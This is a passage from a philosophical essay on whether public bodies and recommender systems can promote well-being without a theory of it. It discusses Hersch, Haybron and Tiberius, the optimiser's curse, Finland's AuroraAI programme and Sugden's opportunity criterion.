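Hersch objects that Hausman's reasoning supports other measures of well-being just as well. Researchers who ask people how satisfied they are with their lives can also appeal to platitudes, since most people agree that adults can usually tell how their lives are going. Platitudes also help to identify the exceptions. In one experiment, finding a dime on a copying machine greatly raised people's reported happiness with their life as a whole, though everyone knows that a dime does little for a life. Surveys, like choices, are therefore good evidence in some conditions and bad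 evidence in others. If a resident's bookings conflict with her survey answers, and platitudes rule out neither, the evidential view gives the city no reason to follow one over the other.

### Remembered and experienced pain

Hersch's clearest example comes from Donald Redelmeier and Daniel Kahneman's 1996 study of colonoscopies. Patients reported their pain during the procedure and afterwards judged how bad it had been overall. These later judgments had almost no correlation with how long the procedure lasted (0.03), but they correlated fairly strongly (0.67) with the average of the worst pain the patient had reported and the mean pain over the last three minutes. Psychologists call this pattern the peak-end rule.

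Suppose one patient reports pain of 4 out of 10 for seven minutes, then 7, 8 and 9 in the last three. His total is 52 and his peak-end average is 8.5. A second patient goes through the same ten minutes and then three more at 3, 2 and 1. His total is 58, but his peak-end average is 5.5. He will probably remember the procedure as less painful than the first patient does, though he suffered more pain in total.

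These correlations concern what patients remember, though Hersch describes the results as showing what patients prefer. Other experiments tested choices directly. In one that *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak-End Rule* describes, people held a hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. Later they repeated this, then kept the hand in for another 30 seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which most still found painful. When the researchers asked which trial they would rather repeat, most chose the longer one. Hersch reports a similar result for unpleasant sounds. However, *Mental effort and discomfort*, a study of a demanding mental task, found that people's average effort and discomfort during the task helped to predict what they remembered, as well as the peak and the end.

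A hospital that knows this has to decide whether to add a few minutes of milder pain to the procedure. It should if it goes by which procedure patients would choose to repeat, but not if it goes by the pain they report at the time.

Hausman could reply that a platitude settles the matter. Everyone agrees that more pain is worse than less, other things being equal. Patients who choose the longer procedure because they have forgotten how long it hurt have a false belief about their options, so their choice is poor evidence of what is better for them. This reply works for forgetful patients. But a patient who has seen both pain charts might still choose the longer procedure because she will live with the memory for years and will dread the next examination less. Her beliefs are then true, and other things are not equal. A hedonist would add up all the pain, including the dread, while a desire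 theorist would ask what she wants once she has seen the charts. There is no platitude about how to weigh a milder memory against three more minutes of discomfort.

Another reply is that different measures of well-being usually agree, so conflicts like this one are rare or unimportant. Hersch disputes this by citing the economist Richard Easterlin, who found that richer people within a country tend to report being happier, but that the link between income and happiness is much weaker across countries and over time. Other economists dispute the finding. If Easterlin is right, a government that measures well-being by income will put much more weight on economic growth than one that uses happiness surveys.

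A defender can also accept that the view sometimes gives no answer. Doctors who get conflicting results from two tests order a third or admit that they don't know, but they still use tests. The city could likewise act on its measures when they agree and, when they conflict, follow bookings because they are easy to collect or because doing so respects residents' autonomy. Hersch allows that such reasons may count, but points out that they don't make bookings a better measure of well-being. He concludes that policy-makers must commit to a theory of well-being, rely on practical reasons alone or stop trying to promote well-being. In 2020 he extended this argument to other attempts to do without a theory. The objection succeeds against the claim that preferences deserve priority because they are the best evidence, but not against the more modest claim that they are some evidence.

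### What optimisation does to evidence

Economists typically use preferences to compare a few policies, but a recommender searches hundreds or thousands of options for the highest score. The search itself makes that score misleading.

Let W be how good an event would be for the resident, compared with the average event on the calendar, and let S be the assistant's score for it. Suppose that the score equals the benefit plus an error, so S = W + error. Suppose also that W and the error are independent and that each follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, with mean zero. The expected benefit of an event with score s is then

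E[W | S = s] = s · var(W) / (var(W) + var(error)).

Here var means variance, which measures how widely a quantity spreads around its mean. The fraction is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in benefit. Any error makes the fraction less than 1, because events with high scores tend to have had errors that raised their scores as well as being good.

If W has a variance of 1 and the error has a variance of 3, the fraction is 1/4, and an event with a score of 4 has an expected benefit of 1. The more events the assistant searches, the higher the top score will be:

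| Events searched | Average top score | Average benefit of the top-scoring event |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.1 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 6.5 | 1.6 |

The gap between score and benefit grows from about 2.3 to about 4.9. Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse. In this model the assistant is still right to recommend the event with the top score, since a higher score always means a higher expected benefit. But if the engineers told the council that the recommendation was worth 6.5 to the resident, they would overstate its expected benefit about fourfold.

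The recommendation itself can be wrong if some scores contain more error than others. Suppose the scores for comedy nights are based on clicks and have an error variance of 3, while the score for the choir is based on the resident's reflection that Sunday and has an error variance of 1. A comedy night with a score of 4 has an expected benefit of 1. The choir, with a score of 2.5, has an expected benefit of 1.25, so it is the better choice despite its lower score.

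Errors may also be rare and large. Suppose the calendar has 100 listings and every score is exact except one, which is 10 too high because the listing has a misleading photograph. If that listing is no better or worse than the rest on average, it will almost certainly come top, but its expected benefit is zero, the same as that of a listing picked at random. The best listing has an expected benefit of about 2.5. An economist who used the same scores to estimate the average benefit of the calendar would be out by only 0.1. Hausman's conditions therefore have to hold more strictly for an optimiser than for an economist. True beliefs in 99 cases out of 100 may be enough for cost-benefit analysis, but a recommender will select the remaining case, and a system that changes the beliefs behind people's choices can create more such cases.

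To correct for error in the simpler model, the city needs to know what fraction of the variance in scores comes from benefit, and it can't work this out from the scores alone. If the variance is 4, benefit might account for 1 and error for 3, or the other way round. A score of 5 would mean an expected benefit of 1.25 in the first case and 3.75 in the second. Collecting more clicks averages out only the errors that vary from click to click. If a resident always clicks on comedy out of habit, the habit will look like a benefit however many years of clicks the city collects.

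The city therefore needs an independent measure of well-being, such as a later survey about how the evening affected people's lives. If the survey answer also equals W plus an error, and that error is unrelated to the error in the score, then the covariance of the two measures (how far they rise and fall together) equals var(W), and the city can calculate the fraction. But this works only if the survey tracks well-being, and another measure could give a very different fraction.

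The colonoscopy figures show roughly how much the fraction depends on the measure of well-being. In this model, the fraction is the square of the correlation between the signal, here patients' remembered pain, and well-being. If the length of the procedure were the right measure of how bad it was for them, the fraction would be 0.03 squared, or about 0.001, and their memories would be almost worthless as evidence. If the peak-end average were the right measure, the fraction would be 0.67 squared, or about 0.45. Neither measure is likely to be exactly right, but someone has to choose a measure before anyone can say how good the memories are as evidence.

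Platitudes don't help much with this choice. Nearly everyone agrees that laughter and company are good for people, but they don't agree on how much an evening of one is worth compared with an evening of the other, and a variance depends on such amounts. Platitudes are enough when the city removes misleading listings, disregards accidental bookings and offers the resident a short list to choose from. But if it ranks thousands of events by score and reports the result as a gain in well-being, it is relying on a particular measure of well-being and needs a reason for choosing that measure over others.

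## Pragmatic subjectivism: deferring to people's own views of their good

A city that ranks events by benefit needs a standard of benefit, but it could let each resident supply her own. The assistant would then look for enjoyable evenings for people who think pleasure makes their lives go well, and for evenings of prayer for the neighbour who thinks prayer does. Haybron and Tiberius call this approach pragmatic subjectivism in *Normative Foundations for Well-Being Policy* (2012; revised version published 2015). Hersch, in *No Theory-Free Lunches in Well-Being Policy* (2020), calls it the most promising attempt to guide policy without a theory of well-being, but argues that it fails.

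Pragmatic subjectivism is the view that public bodies should defer to people's own views of their good. It makes no claim about what well-being is, unlike subjectivism about well-being, which holds that what is good for a person depends on her attitudes and includes the preference-satisfaction theory. An official who follows Aristotle and thinks that a life spent on pleasure is a poor one can therefore still help hedonists find pleasure. Similarly, hospital kitchens cook kosher meals without deciding whether God forbade pork.

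Haybron and Tiberius disagree about what well-being is. Tiberius holds that it consists in fulfilling one's values, and Haybron that it consists in fulfilling one's nature, including one's emotional nature. They could write the paper together because their standard for policy doesn't require either view to be true. But both think a person's good depends heavily on what she is like as an individual, so they had less disagreement to set aside than a hedonist and an Aristotelian would.

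### The argument for deference

The argument is about whose standard of "better off" governments should use when they try to make people better off. It assumes that governments may sometimes try to do this, which some liberals deny.

Haybron and Tiberius argue from respect for persons that a policy meant to benefit people must be justifiable from those people's own point of view. Suppose city officials close the pubs early because they believe that drinkers waste their lives. One resident thinks that evenings at the pub with his friends are the best part of his week. The officials can't justify the early closing to him as being for his good, since he doesn't think it benefits him. They could still justify it by citing the noise that keeps his neighbours awake, because that reason doesn't depend on any benefit to him.

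Respect also rules out relying on a subjectivist theory. An Aristotelian could object if the city assumed that his good consists in getting what he wants, just as a hedonist could object if it assumed that hers consists in excellence. Haybron and Tiberius conclude that policy may not assume any view of well-being. It should promote what its beneficiaries see as good for them, such as pleasure for hedonists and excellence for Aristotelians.

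Haybron and Tiberius also argue that experts know too little about well-being to overrule people. In a passage that Hersch quotes, they write that the risk of error about the nature of well-being is substantial even with expert guidance. This premise is more about ends than means. A doctor knows better than most patients which drugs lower blood pressure, but no profession has comparable knowledge of how much a longer life is worth compared with a more enjoyable one. Haybron and Tiberius add that people's own views of their good tend not to be radically mistaken.

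These premises support deference in different ways. Respect gives the city a reason to defer to residents even if experts know better. If experts don't know what is good for residents, the city has one less reason to overrule them, but it doesn't follow that residents know what is good for themselves.

### Why values and not preferences

Haybron and Tiberius argue that policy-makers should promote personal welfare values, the values a person sees as bearing on her own well-being, rather than follow every preference. Hersch gives two reasons for this choice: values are more robust than preferences, and personal welfare values, unlike many other values, concern the person's own good.

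Each reason excludes something the resident with the comedy bookings wants. She may want to see a comedian on Tuesday and no longer care by Thursday. Singing with other people is a better candidate for a value, because she has cared about it for fifteen years and judges her life partly by whether she does it. She may value swimming lessons for the neighbours' children just as firmly. If she doesn't think the lessons make her own life go better, they are not among her personal welfare values, though the city may have other reasons to provide them.

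An assistant that followed such values would need much more than a click log. It would have to find out what the resident values, which of those things she regards as part of her own good, and their relative importance to her. It would then have to predict how well each activity would serve those values. Suppose she names friendship, health and laughter. The city estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much a season of each activity would contribute to each value. It then multiplies each estimate by the weight she gives that value and adds up the results for each activity.

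| Activity | Friendship | Health | Laughter | Score with weights 5, 3, 2 | Score with weights 3, 5, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choir | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 4.9 | 3.5 |
| Pool | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 3.9 | 5.3 |
| Comedy | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 2.8 | 2.4 |

The choir comes first if friendship has a weight of 5 and health a weight of 3, and the pool comes first if the weights are reversed. She might well give both sets of weights, putting friendship first when asked to rank her values, but health first when asked what she would most regret neglecting, because that question reminds her of her father's heart attack. Haybron and Tiberius suggest several ways of finding out what people value, but concede that no method is canonical and that what someone values will often be partly indeterminate. In such cases, the engineer's choice of question determines which activity comes first.

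For larger-scale policy, Haybron and Tiberius recommend that the headline measures of well-being include subjective well-being, which covers how people feel and how satisfied they are with their lives. They recommend it because so many people value it deeply. They don't claim that well-being consists in feeling good or being satisfied, so a resident who cares little for either could reasonably ask the city to judge her life by something else.

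### Three requirements for a theory-free account

Hersch sets three requirements for any account that would let policy-makers promote well-being without a theory of it. It must be an account of well-being as a whole, give useful guidance, and not rely on a substantive theory of well-being. He argues that every existing attempt fails at least one requirement.

The philosopher Sam Wren-Lewis, for example, proposes treating well-being as a primary good. John Rawls used that term for things, such as income and basic liberties, that people need whatever else they want from life. Someone with severe depression may be unable to pursue any plan, religious or secular, so the state can treat her without judging between plans. Hersch replies that this argument covers only psychological well-being, and only as a means to people's other aims, so it isn't an account of well-being as a whole. He adds that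 this is no criticism if Wren-Lewis never meant to give such an account. A city could adopt the proposal for its counselling service and honestly say that it helps residents pursue their own aims. But the city couldn't use the proposal to decide whether to recommend the choir or the pool to someone well enough to enjoy both.

In later work Wren-Lewis treats people's feelings and sense of purpose as good indicators of well-being in most conditions. Hersch objects that this gives no guidance when those indicators conflict with people's preferences, and he makes the same complaint about Hausman's evidential view. Hersch also notes that Wren-Lewis calls his reasons "relatively theory-neutral", and suspects that they rest on a vague theory of well-being.

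The philosopher Anna Alexandrova doubts that policy needs an account of well-being as a whole. She argues that claims about well-being make sense only in particular contexts, so that doing well means one thing for a small child and another for a patient in a hospice. Hersch agrees that a minister of education can usually manage with a limited account. A prime minister who divides a budget between schools, hospitals and defence cannot, because she has to compare their effects on people's lives. Recommendation software that suggests evening activities is closer to the minister of education, while software that chooses between debt advice, a training course and therapy for the same person has to make comparisons like the prime minister's.

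The requirement of useful guidance is a matter of degree. Hersch thinks it would be too much to ask an account to pick the single best policy, and too little to ask it only to rule out a few. A defender of a theory-free account can therefore argue that the modest guidance it gives is enough. Hersch also concludes from the failure of several accounts that no account can meet all three requirements, but a better account than those he surveys might still succeed.

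### Identifying the values that concern a person's own good

Hersch finds no obvious failure in pragmatic subjectivism, but he thinks it looks promising because Haybron and Tiberius leave its difficult parts undeveloped. One of these is how to distinguish a person's welfare values from their other values. Haybron and Tiberius call this a practical question and leave it for another occasion. They think this is acceptable because most policy deals with values that are easy to classify, such as health, enjoyment and freedom from suffering.

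Other values are harder to classify, such as the value a father places on his daughter's education. A hedonist will count her education as part of the father's good only if it brings him pleasure, while an objective-list theorist may say that being a good parent benefits him whether or not he enjoys it. If the city has to decide whether the value concerns his own welfare, it seems to need a theory of welfare first.

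The obvious reply is that the city can ask him. Personal welfare values are by definition the ones he sees as bearing on his well-being, so his own classification determines which values count, whatever theory he uses to reach it. The city needs only the concept of well-being, not a theory of what his well-being consists in.

This answers much of the objection, but it makes the wording of the question very important. Few people have sorted their values in this way before answering a survey. If the city asks the father what makes him happy, he will give the values a hedonist would look for. If it asks what he most wants, he will give a desire theorist's list, and if it asks what makes a life worthwhile, he may talk about duty. An engineer can reduce the bias by asking several versions of the question and showing him where his answers differ, but most people won't spend that much time on a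 message about evening classes.

### Whether people are usually right

Hersch also objects that the city has no grounds for trusting people's values once it has found them. Haybron and Tiberius accept that people can be wrong about their own good. To support the claim that people are seldom radically wrong, they need a standard to judge by, and the only one available seems to be a theory of well-being. If the city instead treats people's values as always right, it has adopted subjectivism as its theory and rejected the objectivist view that someone can sincerely value a thing that does her no good. Hersch concludes that the study of how people know about well-being does not favour any one theory of it.

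Asking more people doesn't solve the problem. Suppose 1,001 people independently answer the same yes-or-no question about well-being. If each has a 55% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 99.9% of the time, but this falls to about 0.1% if each has a 45% chance. Agreement is therefore strong evidence only if people are more likely to be right than wrong, which is the point in dispute.

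Haybron and Tiberius can appeal to their argument that all the major theories agree on the things that matter most for most people, and that most people value those things too. This agreement is some evidence that people's values are broadly right, and it doesn't require anyone to choose a theory. Hersch accepts that pragmatic subjectivism escapes his objections if it stays within this area of agreement. But he says it is then redundant, because any of the theories would have given the city the same advice. Deferring to people's values would help more where the theories disagree, but the agreement elsewhere gives no reason to trust people's values in those cases.

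The charge of redundancy is too strong in one respect. Two cities could fund the same clinics, one on the grounds that hedonism is true and the other on the grounds that residents value their health. An Aristotelian resident can complain that the first city is acting on a theory of well-being he rejects, but he has no such complaint against the second. Haybron and Tiberius care about whether the government can justify its policy to him, so the difference in justification matters to them even when the clinics are the same.

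The charge is also stronger against national policy than against software that writes to one person at a time. Hersch argued in *The Narrowed Domain of Disagreement for Well-Being Policy* (2018) that theories of well-being disagree less about policy than about life in general, because policy-makers in a liberal democracy stay out of much of private life, deal with groups rather than individuals, and can ignore philosophers' imaginary cases. One of his examples is a woman who wants to buy her husband a birthday present but becomes very anxious looking for the perfect one. Buying the present is good for her on a preference-satisfaction theory, but may be bad for her on a theory based only on her state of mind. The government can ignore this disagreement because it has no business encouraging or discouraging birthday presents.

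A personal assistant faces exactly this sort of case, since it must either remind her about the birthday or leave her in peace. Hersch also imagines social scientists discovering that Bach is bad for people and Nicki Minaj is good for them, and expects that a liberal government would do nothing. But a music recommender chooses songs for people all day. A public body that runs a personalised service loses much of the protection that comes from dealing with groups and staying out of private life, and it has to face the questions on which theories of well-being disagree.

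### Deferring out of respect

A pragmatic subjectivist can reply that the city defers to residents out of respect, so it doesn't have to show that they are usually right. Similarly, a solicitor draws up a will without first checking that the client is leaving the money to the most deserving relative, because the client is entitled to decide, even unwisely. Hersch mentions respect as a rationale in a footnote, quoting Haybron and Tiberius on "deference to citizens' values in promoting their interest", but his main objection concerns accuracy.

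If respect is enough to justify deference, the objection about reliability is much weaker. A resident might refuse an operation because she cares more about keeping her body whole than about living longer. An official may believe that she is making a terrible mistake about her own good and still think that the decision is hers. If she instead refuses because she wrongly believes that the operation never works, she is mistaken about the means to something she values, and the official can correct her without questioning her values.

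With this reply, the city can tell the council that the assistant helped residents pursue what they regard as good for them. It can't add that residents are better off as a result, because that would require their views to be at least roughly correct. In Hersch's terms, the city has a fair procedure for serving people, but not an account of well-being. This limit may matter little for a service that recommends evening classes. It would matter more to a finance ministry that wanted to compare the service's effects on people's lives with those of a new hospital wing.

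Respect alone also doesn't explain why the city should follow only the values that concern a person's own good. If a resident asks for more swimming lessons for the neighbours' children, discounting her request because the lessons wouldn't benefit her hardly shows her respect. The restriction makes sense only if the city is trying to benefit her. Haybron and Tiberius can combine respect with this aim. The aim of benefiting her determines which of her values are relevant, and respect determines whose standard of benefit the city uses. This combination is coherent and doesn't depend on a theory of well-being, but it does depend on a moral view about how governments should treat people, which some citizens may reject as firmly as others reject hedonism.

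The combination becomes strained if the city has no idea whether people's values track their good. If someone follows a stranger's directions to the station with no reason to think the stranger knows the way, he can say he is being polite, but it is odd for him to say he is trying to catch a train. The city avoids this problem if it has modest grounds for trusting residents, such as the agreement between theories of well-being about health and suffering. Those grounds are weakest for choices where residents' ideas of the good differ most, so the case for deference on those choices has to rest almost entirely on respect.

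Deference can also accommodate people who don't trust their own judgment. The devout neighbour may think that his good is whatever God wills for him, and that his own opinion is worth little. If he wants a priest's advice to count for more than his own plans, the assistant can follow that wish and still defer to his view of his good, which includes his view of who knows best. Small children and people with severe dementia are a harder problem, since some of them have no view of their good to follow.

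### Endorsed veridical experiences

Hersch thinks that policy-makers should stop trying to avoid theories of well-being and rely on several of them as even-handedly as possible. He borrows the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos's distinction between the hard core of a research programme, which its supporters refuse to abandon, and a protective belt of assumptions that they adjust when something goes wrong. Desire theorists, for example, will switch from actual desires to informed ones when a critic points out that people can want food they don't know they're allergic to, but they won't give up the idea that a person's good depends on her attitudes. Hersch tries to identify the hard core of each family of theories and combine these cores.

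He illustrates the method with three friends who can't agree on a sport to watch. Amy follows basketball because she loves ball games, Ben follows tennis because he likes sports without physical contact, and Casey follows relay racing because she thinks team sports are best. They can all watch volleyball, which is a ball game played by teams without physical contact.

Hersch defines well-being for the purposes of policy as endorsed veridical experiences, meaning experiences of real things that the person approves of. The definition combines conditions from three kinds of theory. Only a person's experiences can be part of her well-being, a condition taken from theories that locate well-being in states of mind, such as hedonism. She must also endorse whatever benefits her, which is a looser condition than wanting it beforehand and comes from desire theories. Finally, the thing must actually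 occur, a condition taken from objective-list theories.

Each condition rules out some apparent benefits. Life in Nozick's experience machine doesn't qualify because the novel and the friends are not real. Free concert seats do nothing for a man who is indifferent to music, because he doesn't endorse what he hears. A researcher whose work leads to a cure gains nothing from it if she never finds out, a result that Hersch finds reasonable. His account resembles one that the philosopher Wayne Sumner considered, on which a person benefits when she desires something, it happens and she is aware of it. Sumner offered this as a reasonable account of well-being itself, whereas Hersch wants only a useful compromise.

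The requirement that things actually occur is the weakest of the three, because it captures so little of what objective-list theorists believe. Hersch considered requiring that they be objectively good, but that would be circular in an account meant to tell policy-makers what is good. He also considered requiring that they be human excellences, but that would exclude theorists whose lists have nothing to do with excellence. Requiring only that things occur excludes none of these theorists, but it admits things that some of them reject. Rawls's mathematician really does count the blades of grass, experiences the counting and endorses it, so Hersch's account implies that it is good for him. An objective-list theorist can still think that he is wasting his life. A hedonist can similarly deny that a struggling artist's miserable life is good for her, even though it is real and she endorses it.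 Theorists need not accept everything that meets the three requirements, just as Amy can love ball games without enjoying every sport with a ball.

Hersch admits that supporters of each theory will disagree with some of the account's implications, but asks them to accept it as a compromise. He also admits that no existing measure fits the account well, and suspects that the best one would be an index with a component for each requirement. The results would then depend on how the components were combined. Suppose life in the experience machine scores 10 out of 10 for experience, 10 for endorsement and 0 for existence. Averaging the components gives 6.7, while multiplying them gives 0. Hersch makes all three conditions necessary, so a simple average would misrepresent his account.

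A city could do a rough version of this by checking that the resident went to the event, then asking her what it was like and whether she is glad she spent the evening that way. Her click on the listing would count for little, because she clicked before experiencing the event.

Hersch also adopts the philosopher Tim Taylor's idea of a well-being marker, which is anything that constitutes, promotes or merely indicates well-being. Theorists who disagree about whether health is good in itself or only useful can agree that it is a marker, and a city can measure it without settling their argument. Hersch warns that when a marker merely indicates well-being, the correlation may break down once policy-makers act on it. For example, people who go out three evenings a week may be happier than people who stay in, but perhaps only because happy people like going out. An assistant that pushed everyone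 to go out more could then increase the number of evenings out without making anyone's life better.

### AuroraAI in Finland

Finland planned a public service that would have raised most of these questions. Its Ministry of Finance ran AuroraAI, a national artificial intelligence programme, from January 2020 to December 2022. In *Trust in Public Sector AI*, Dan, Kalliokoski and Shahzad (2024) describe a planned network of public, private and voluntary services that would recommend help to people when events in their lives required it. They quote an official description that calls people's well-being the programme's "ultimate goal".

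In *Re-enchanted by AuroraAI*, the sociologist Aaro Tupasela, who sat on the programme's ethics board, reproduces a 2020 slide showing how the system was supposed to work. Analysts would pick a life event, collect data from surveys and other sources on the well-being of people going through it, and sort those people into clusters. An algorithm would match the clusters with services, recommend services to individuals and learn from their feedback. The developers also planned to give each citizen a "digital twin", a data model of their situation that they could use to understand and improve their life.

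The programme's documents differ on whose idea of well-being the system would serve. On one slide, users would in future define their own goals and AuroraAI would describe a path to them, which is close to pragmatic subjectivism. But the programme's entry in a collection of public-sector innovations, OECD's *The AuroraAI*, describes matching services to people's "real needs", so that citizens stop using the wrong services at the wrong time. One of Dan and colleagues' interviewees hoped to address needs before people realised they had them. The abstract of a related book chapter, *Personalised public services powered by AI*, mentions both helping citizens reach their goals and helping them avoid "unwanted choices", without specifying who considers the choices unwanted.

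A person can need something by her own standards without noticing it. Someone who values her health may not know that she needs a blood test, and a service that tells her so is deferring to her values. But if officials decide that a teenager needs more ambition, they are applying their own standard. AuroraAI's designers would have had to separate these cases, and grouping people into clusters makes that harder. Another interviewee asked whether he could refuse to belong to a segment if he thought the data gave a wrong picture of him. Under pragmatic subjectivism, what he said about his own values would have to override the cluster's average.

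The developers ran into the problem when they discussed how to motivate users. They considered rewarding people for reaching goals, but Tupasela reports that they dropped the idea because they realised that a government that hands out such rewards takes a position on what a good life is. They then considered letting users set their own goals, but abandoned this too because they didn't know who would decide whether a goal, such as lying on a beach drinking beer, was appropriate.

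A pragmatic subjectivist would say that if the man sees lying on a beach as good for him, a service that aims at his well-being should help him do it, within the limits of its budget and other people's rights. The developers' hesitation suggests that they didn't fully accept deference once they saw what it required. They may have had a good reason to hesitate, since taxpayers can reasonably refuse to pay for some things however much the recipient values them. But that reason concerns fairness to taxpayers, not whether beer on the beach is good for the man.

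Stakeholders also worried about which private providers could join the network. Excluding some might be anti-competitive, but an open network could recommend crystal healing to cancer patients. Deferring to patients' own views doesn't require the state to recommend crystal healing. Most cancer patients value getting well, and crystals don't cure cancer, so the recommendation fails by the patients' own standard. The state can therefore exclude it on medical evidence, without a theory of well-being.

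The well-being data came from 3X10D, a questionnaire that several Finnish non-governmental organisations developed between 2015 and 2019. Young people answer ten questions about physical, social and cognitive matters and how they are managing in general. Paananen, Alanko and Kainulainen, who work at the college behind the youth service Zekki, describe the questions as a survey of the user's life situation and overall well-being. Zekki uses the answers to suggest sources of help.

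The part of AuroraAI that reached the public was an add-on to Zekki. According to FCAI's *What we learned from AuroraAI* (2023), social workers compiled most of the recommendations by hand. In some larger cities AuroraAI added its own, but it recommended only outreach youth work, whatever a young person answered. Tupasela writes that the programme never produced an AI system. The two accounts may differ only over whether software that always gives the same answer counts as an AI system. Tupasela puts the budget at about 11 million euros, while a ministry official told a panel in 2023 that the technology had cost 10 million. The network was due to go offline at the end of 2023.

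AuroraAI therefore can't show how a preference-optimising public service affects people's lives, because nothing it released adapted its recommendations to the user. It does show how its designers chose to assess well-being. They asked young people a fixed set of questions about how they were doing in areas of life that experts had chosen in advance, rather than inferring well-being from clicks or purchases or asking them what they valued. This is closest to an explicit account of well-being with several components, though the scores come from the users. The planned feedback loop would have added a different standard, since a system that learns from reactions to its recommendations may drift towards whatever users like to receive.

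The figures available for Zekki measure use and satisfaction. European Social Fund Plus reports 100,000 visitors in 2021 and 2022. Of the users, 62% looked at the suggested support and 22% went on to a support service. On a scale from 1 to 5, young people gave the site 4.7 for ease of use but only 3.5 for helping them understand their situation. These figures don't measure whether the people who went on to a service were better off for it, by the questionnaire's standard or their own.

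The programme also aimed to save money, partly by making people happier and healthier so that they would need fewer services. But falling use is a poor measure of success, since people also stop using services when they give up on them. Dan and colleagues warn that the people most willing to share their data may be those who are already doing well.

Zekki's designers would have to ask each user which of the questionnaire's ten areas matter to her own life, and how much, to make it fit pragmatic subjectivism. But AuroraAI's first target group was aged 13 to 16, and respect gives the state less reason to defer to a 13-year-old than to her parents. She may care a lot about her friends and not at all about school. A youth worker who still asks about school is relying on a view of what will be good for her later, which she may not come to share.

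## Serving people's choices without aiming at their well-being

A city that defers to residents' own ideas of what is good for them is still trying to make them better off. It could give up that aim and act more like a public librarian, who lends people the books they ask for and keeps a wide range on the shelves without estimating how much good each book will do its reader. Several philosophers and economists think public institutions should work in roughly this way.

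### Opportunity for people with unstable preferences

In *The opportunity criterion*, Sugden (2004), the economist whose proposal Hausman rejected, defends consumer sovereignty without assuming that consumers have coherent preferences. Consumer sovereignty is the principle that an economy should supply whatever people want and are willing to pay for. Sugden holds that having more opportunity is in each person's interest, whatever she does with it.

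Sugden thinks economists can't assume that people have coherent preferences. When people in experiments face the same choice between two options twice within a few minutes, they choose differently about a quarter of the time. *Taking unconsidered preferences seriously* (Sugden, 2005) also describes an experiment in which Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec played people an annoying noise. The researchers asked each person whether she would listen again for a sum made from the first three digits of her social security number, then asked for the lowest payment she would accept. People with numbers above the median asked for 60% more than the rest, though they all knew where the first sum had come from. Some economists would try to purify such preferences of error, but Sugden doubts that purer ones always exist.

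He argues that people can still value being free to act on preferences like these. In his example, he passes a cabinet of chilled sweet drinks on a hot day. He is thirsty but usually dislikes sweet drinks, and after some hesitation he buys one. He would not have bought it if the cans had been on a lower shelf. His preference for the drink is unstable, but on reflection he is still glad he had the opportunity to buy it.

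Standard decision theory seems to count against Sugden. He imagines Joe, who can pay £11 for a lottery ticket with a 1 in 100 chance of winning £1,000, and can later sell it back for £9. Joe likes risk when unhappy and avoids it when happy, and chance determines his mood on each occasion. If he is unhappy at first and happy later, he will buy the ticket, sell it back and lose £2.

Suppose Joe starts out unhappy. In either mood, he values not buying the ticket at 0 and buying then reselling it at −1. He values buying and keeping it at 2 when he is unhappy and −2 when he is happy. If he is free to resell, there is an even chance that he will, so the expected value of buying, by the preferences he has when unhappy, is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0.5.

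| What Joe may do | Value by his unhappy preferences | Value by his happy preferences | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy and resell | 0.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| Buy but not resell | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Not buy | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Full freedom has the lowest average, and no other weighting of the two moods ranks it first. An adviser who identified Joe's interests with a weighted average of his preferences would therefore take away one of his options.

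Sugden instead identifies Joe with whoever is choosing at the time. Joe wanted to buy when he bought and wanted to sell when he sold, so he had reason to want each option when it arose. On Sugden's rule, one set of options is at least as good as another if, for every option in the second set, the first contains something Joe would like at least as much in any mood. Once Joe has the ticket, being able to resell it improves his options, because if he is happy he would rather lose £2 than keep it. Being able to buy the ticket improves his earlier options for a similar reason, so full freedom ranks first.

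This shows that a person can coherently value such freedom, which is all Sugden wants to show. Someone who cares more about the lost £2 can reject his account of Joe's interests.

The rule also implies that the power to restrict one's own future choices has no value. This is a problem for an assistant, since people often ask software to stop them from doing things. In *Opportunity and Preference Learning*, Sugden accepts that some people want such restrictions, for example to resist addictive products, but considers these cases exceptional. He later concedes, in *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, that he may have been too casual in doubting how common such cases are.

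Sugden compares his role to a financial adviser's. A 30-year-old choosing a pension doesn't need to know whether she will spend it on a cruise, on care or on rehoming stray dogs. Her adviser can tell her that a larger pension is in her interest without judging what matters in her life.

The comparison works because a larger pension buys everything a smaller one does and more. A city with a fixed budget usually has to choose between different opportunities, such as a pool and a concert hall. As Sugden acknowledges, markets provide opportunities to people who have something to trade, so a city that offers free services to people with little money needs some other way to compare their claims.

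### Primary goods and urgent claims

Rawls says in *Social Unity and Primary Goods* that normative economics assumes all rational members of society pursue a single common good, the greatest total utility. He proposes comparing people's shares of primary goods instead. These are basic rights and liberties, freedom of movement and choice of occupation, the powers that go with positions of responsibility, income and wealth, and the social conditions for self-respect.

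In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) wanted a firmer basis for citizens' basic rights than utilitarianism provides. He imagined people agreeing on principles of justice without knowing their place in society or their idea of a good life. They would not know whether they wanted choirs or prayer meetings, but they could still ask for liberty and income, which would help them pursue almost any plan.

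A government that distributes primary goods needn't measure how satisfied people are. Rawls compared a person who is content with milk, bread and beans to one who is distraught without expensive wines and exotic dishes. To make them equally satisfied, a government would have to give the second person more. Rawls thought the second person has no complaint if both have equal incomes and liberties, because citizens can take responsibility for their tastes. Amartya Sen objected that people differ in what they can do with the same goods. This objection is the starting point of the capability approach, which *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) applies to AI.

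Scanlon (1975), in *Preference and urgency*, also denies that the strength of people's desires determines what others owe them. He imagines a man who would give up a decent diet to build a monument to his god. If strength of desire determined what others owed him, his claim to help with the monument would be at least as strong as a claim to help in getting enough to eat. Scanlon thinks it isn't, because he holds that the urgency of a claim depends on an objective standard, meaning one that isn't based solely on the preferences of the people affected.

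The man's neighbours can accept this standard without believing that food would do him more good than the monument. They may even agree that the monument would make his life go better, but deny that he can demand stone for it from them as he can demand food. However, in the 2003 reprint of the essay, Scanlon calls the standards he is looking for "criteria of well-being", so he thought he was still discussing well-being.

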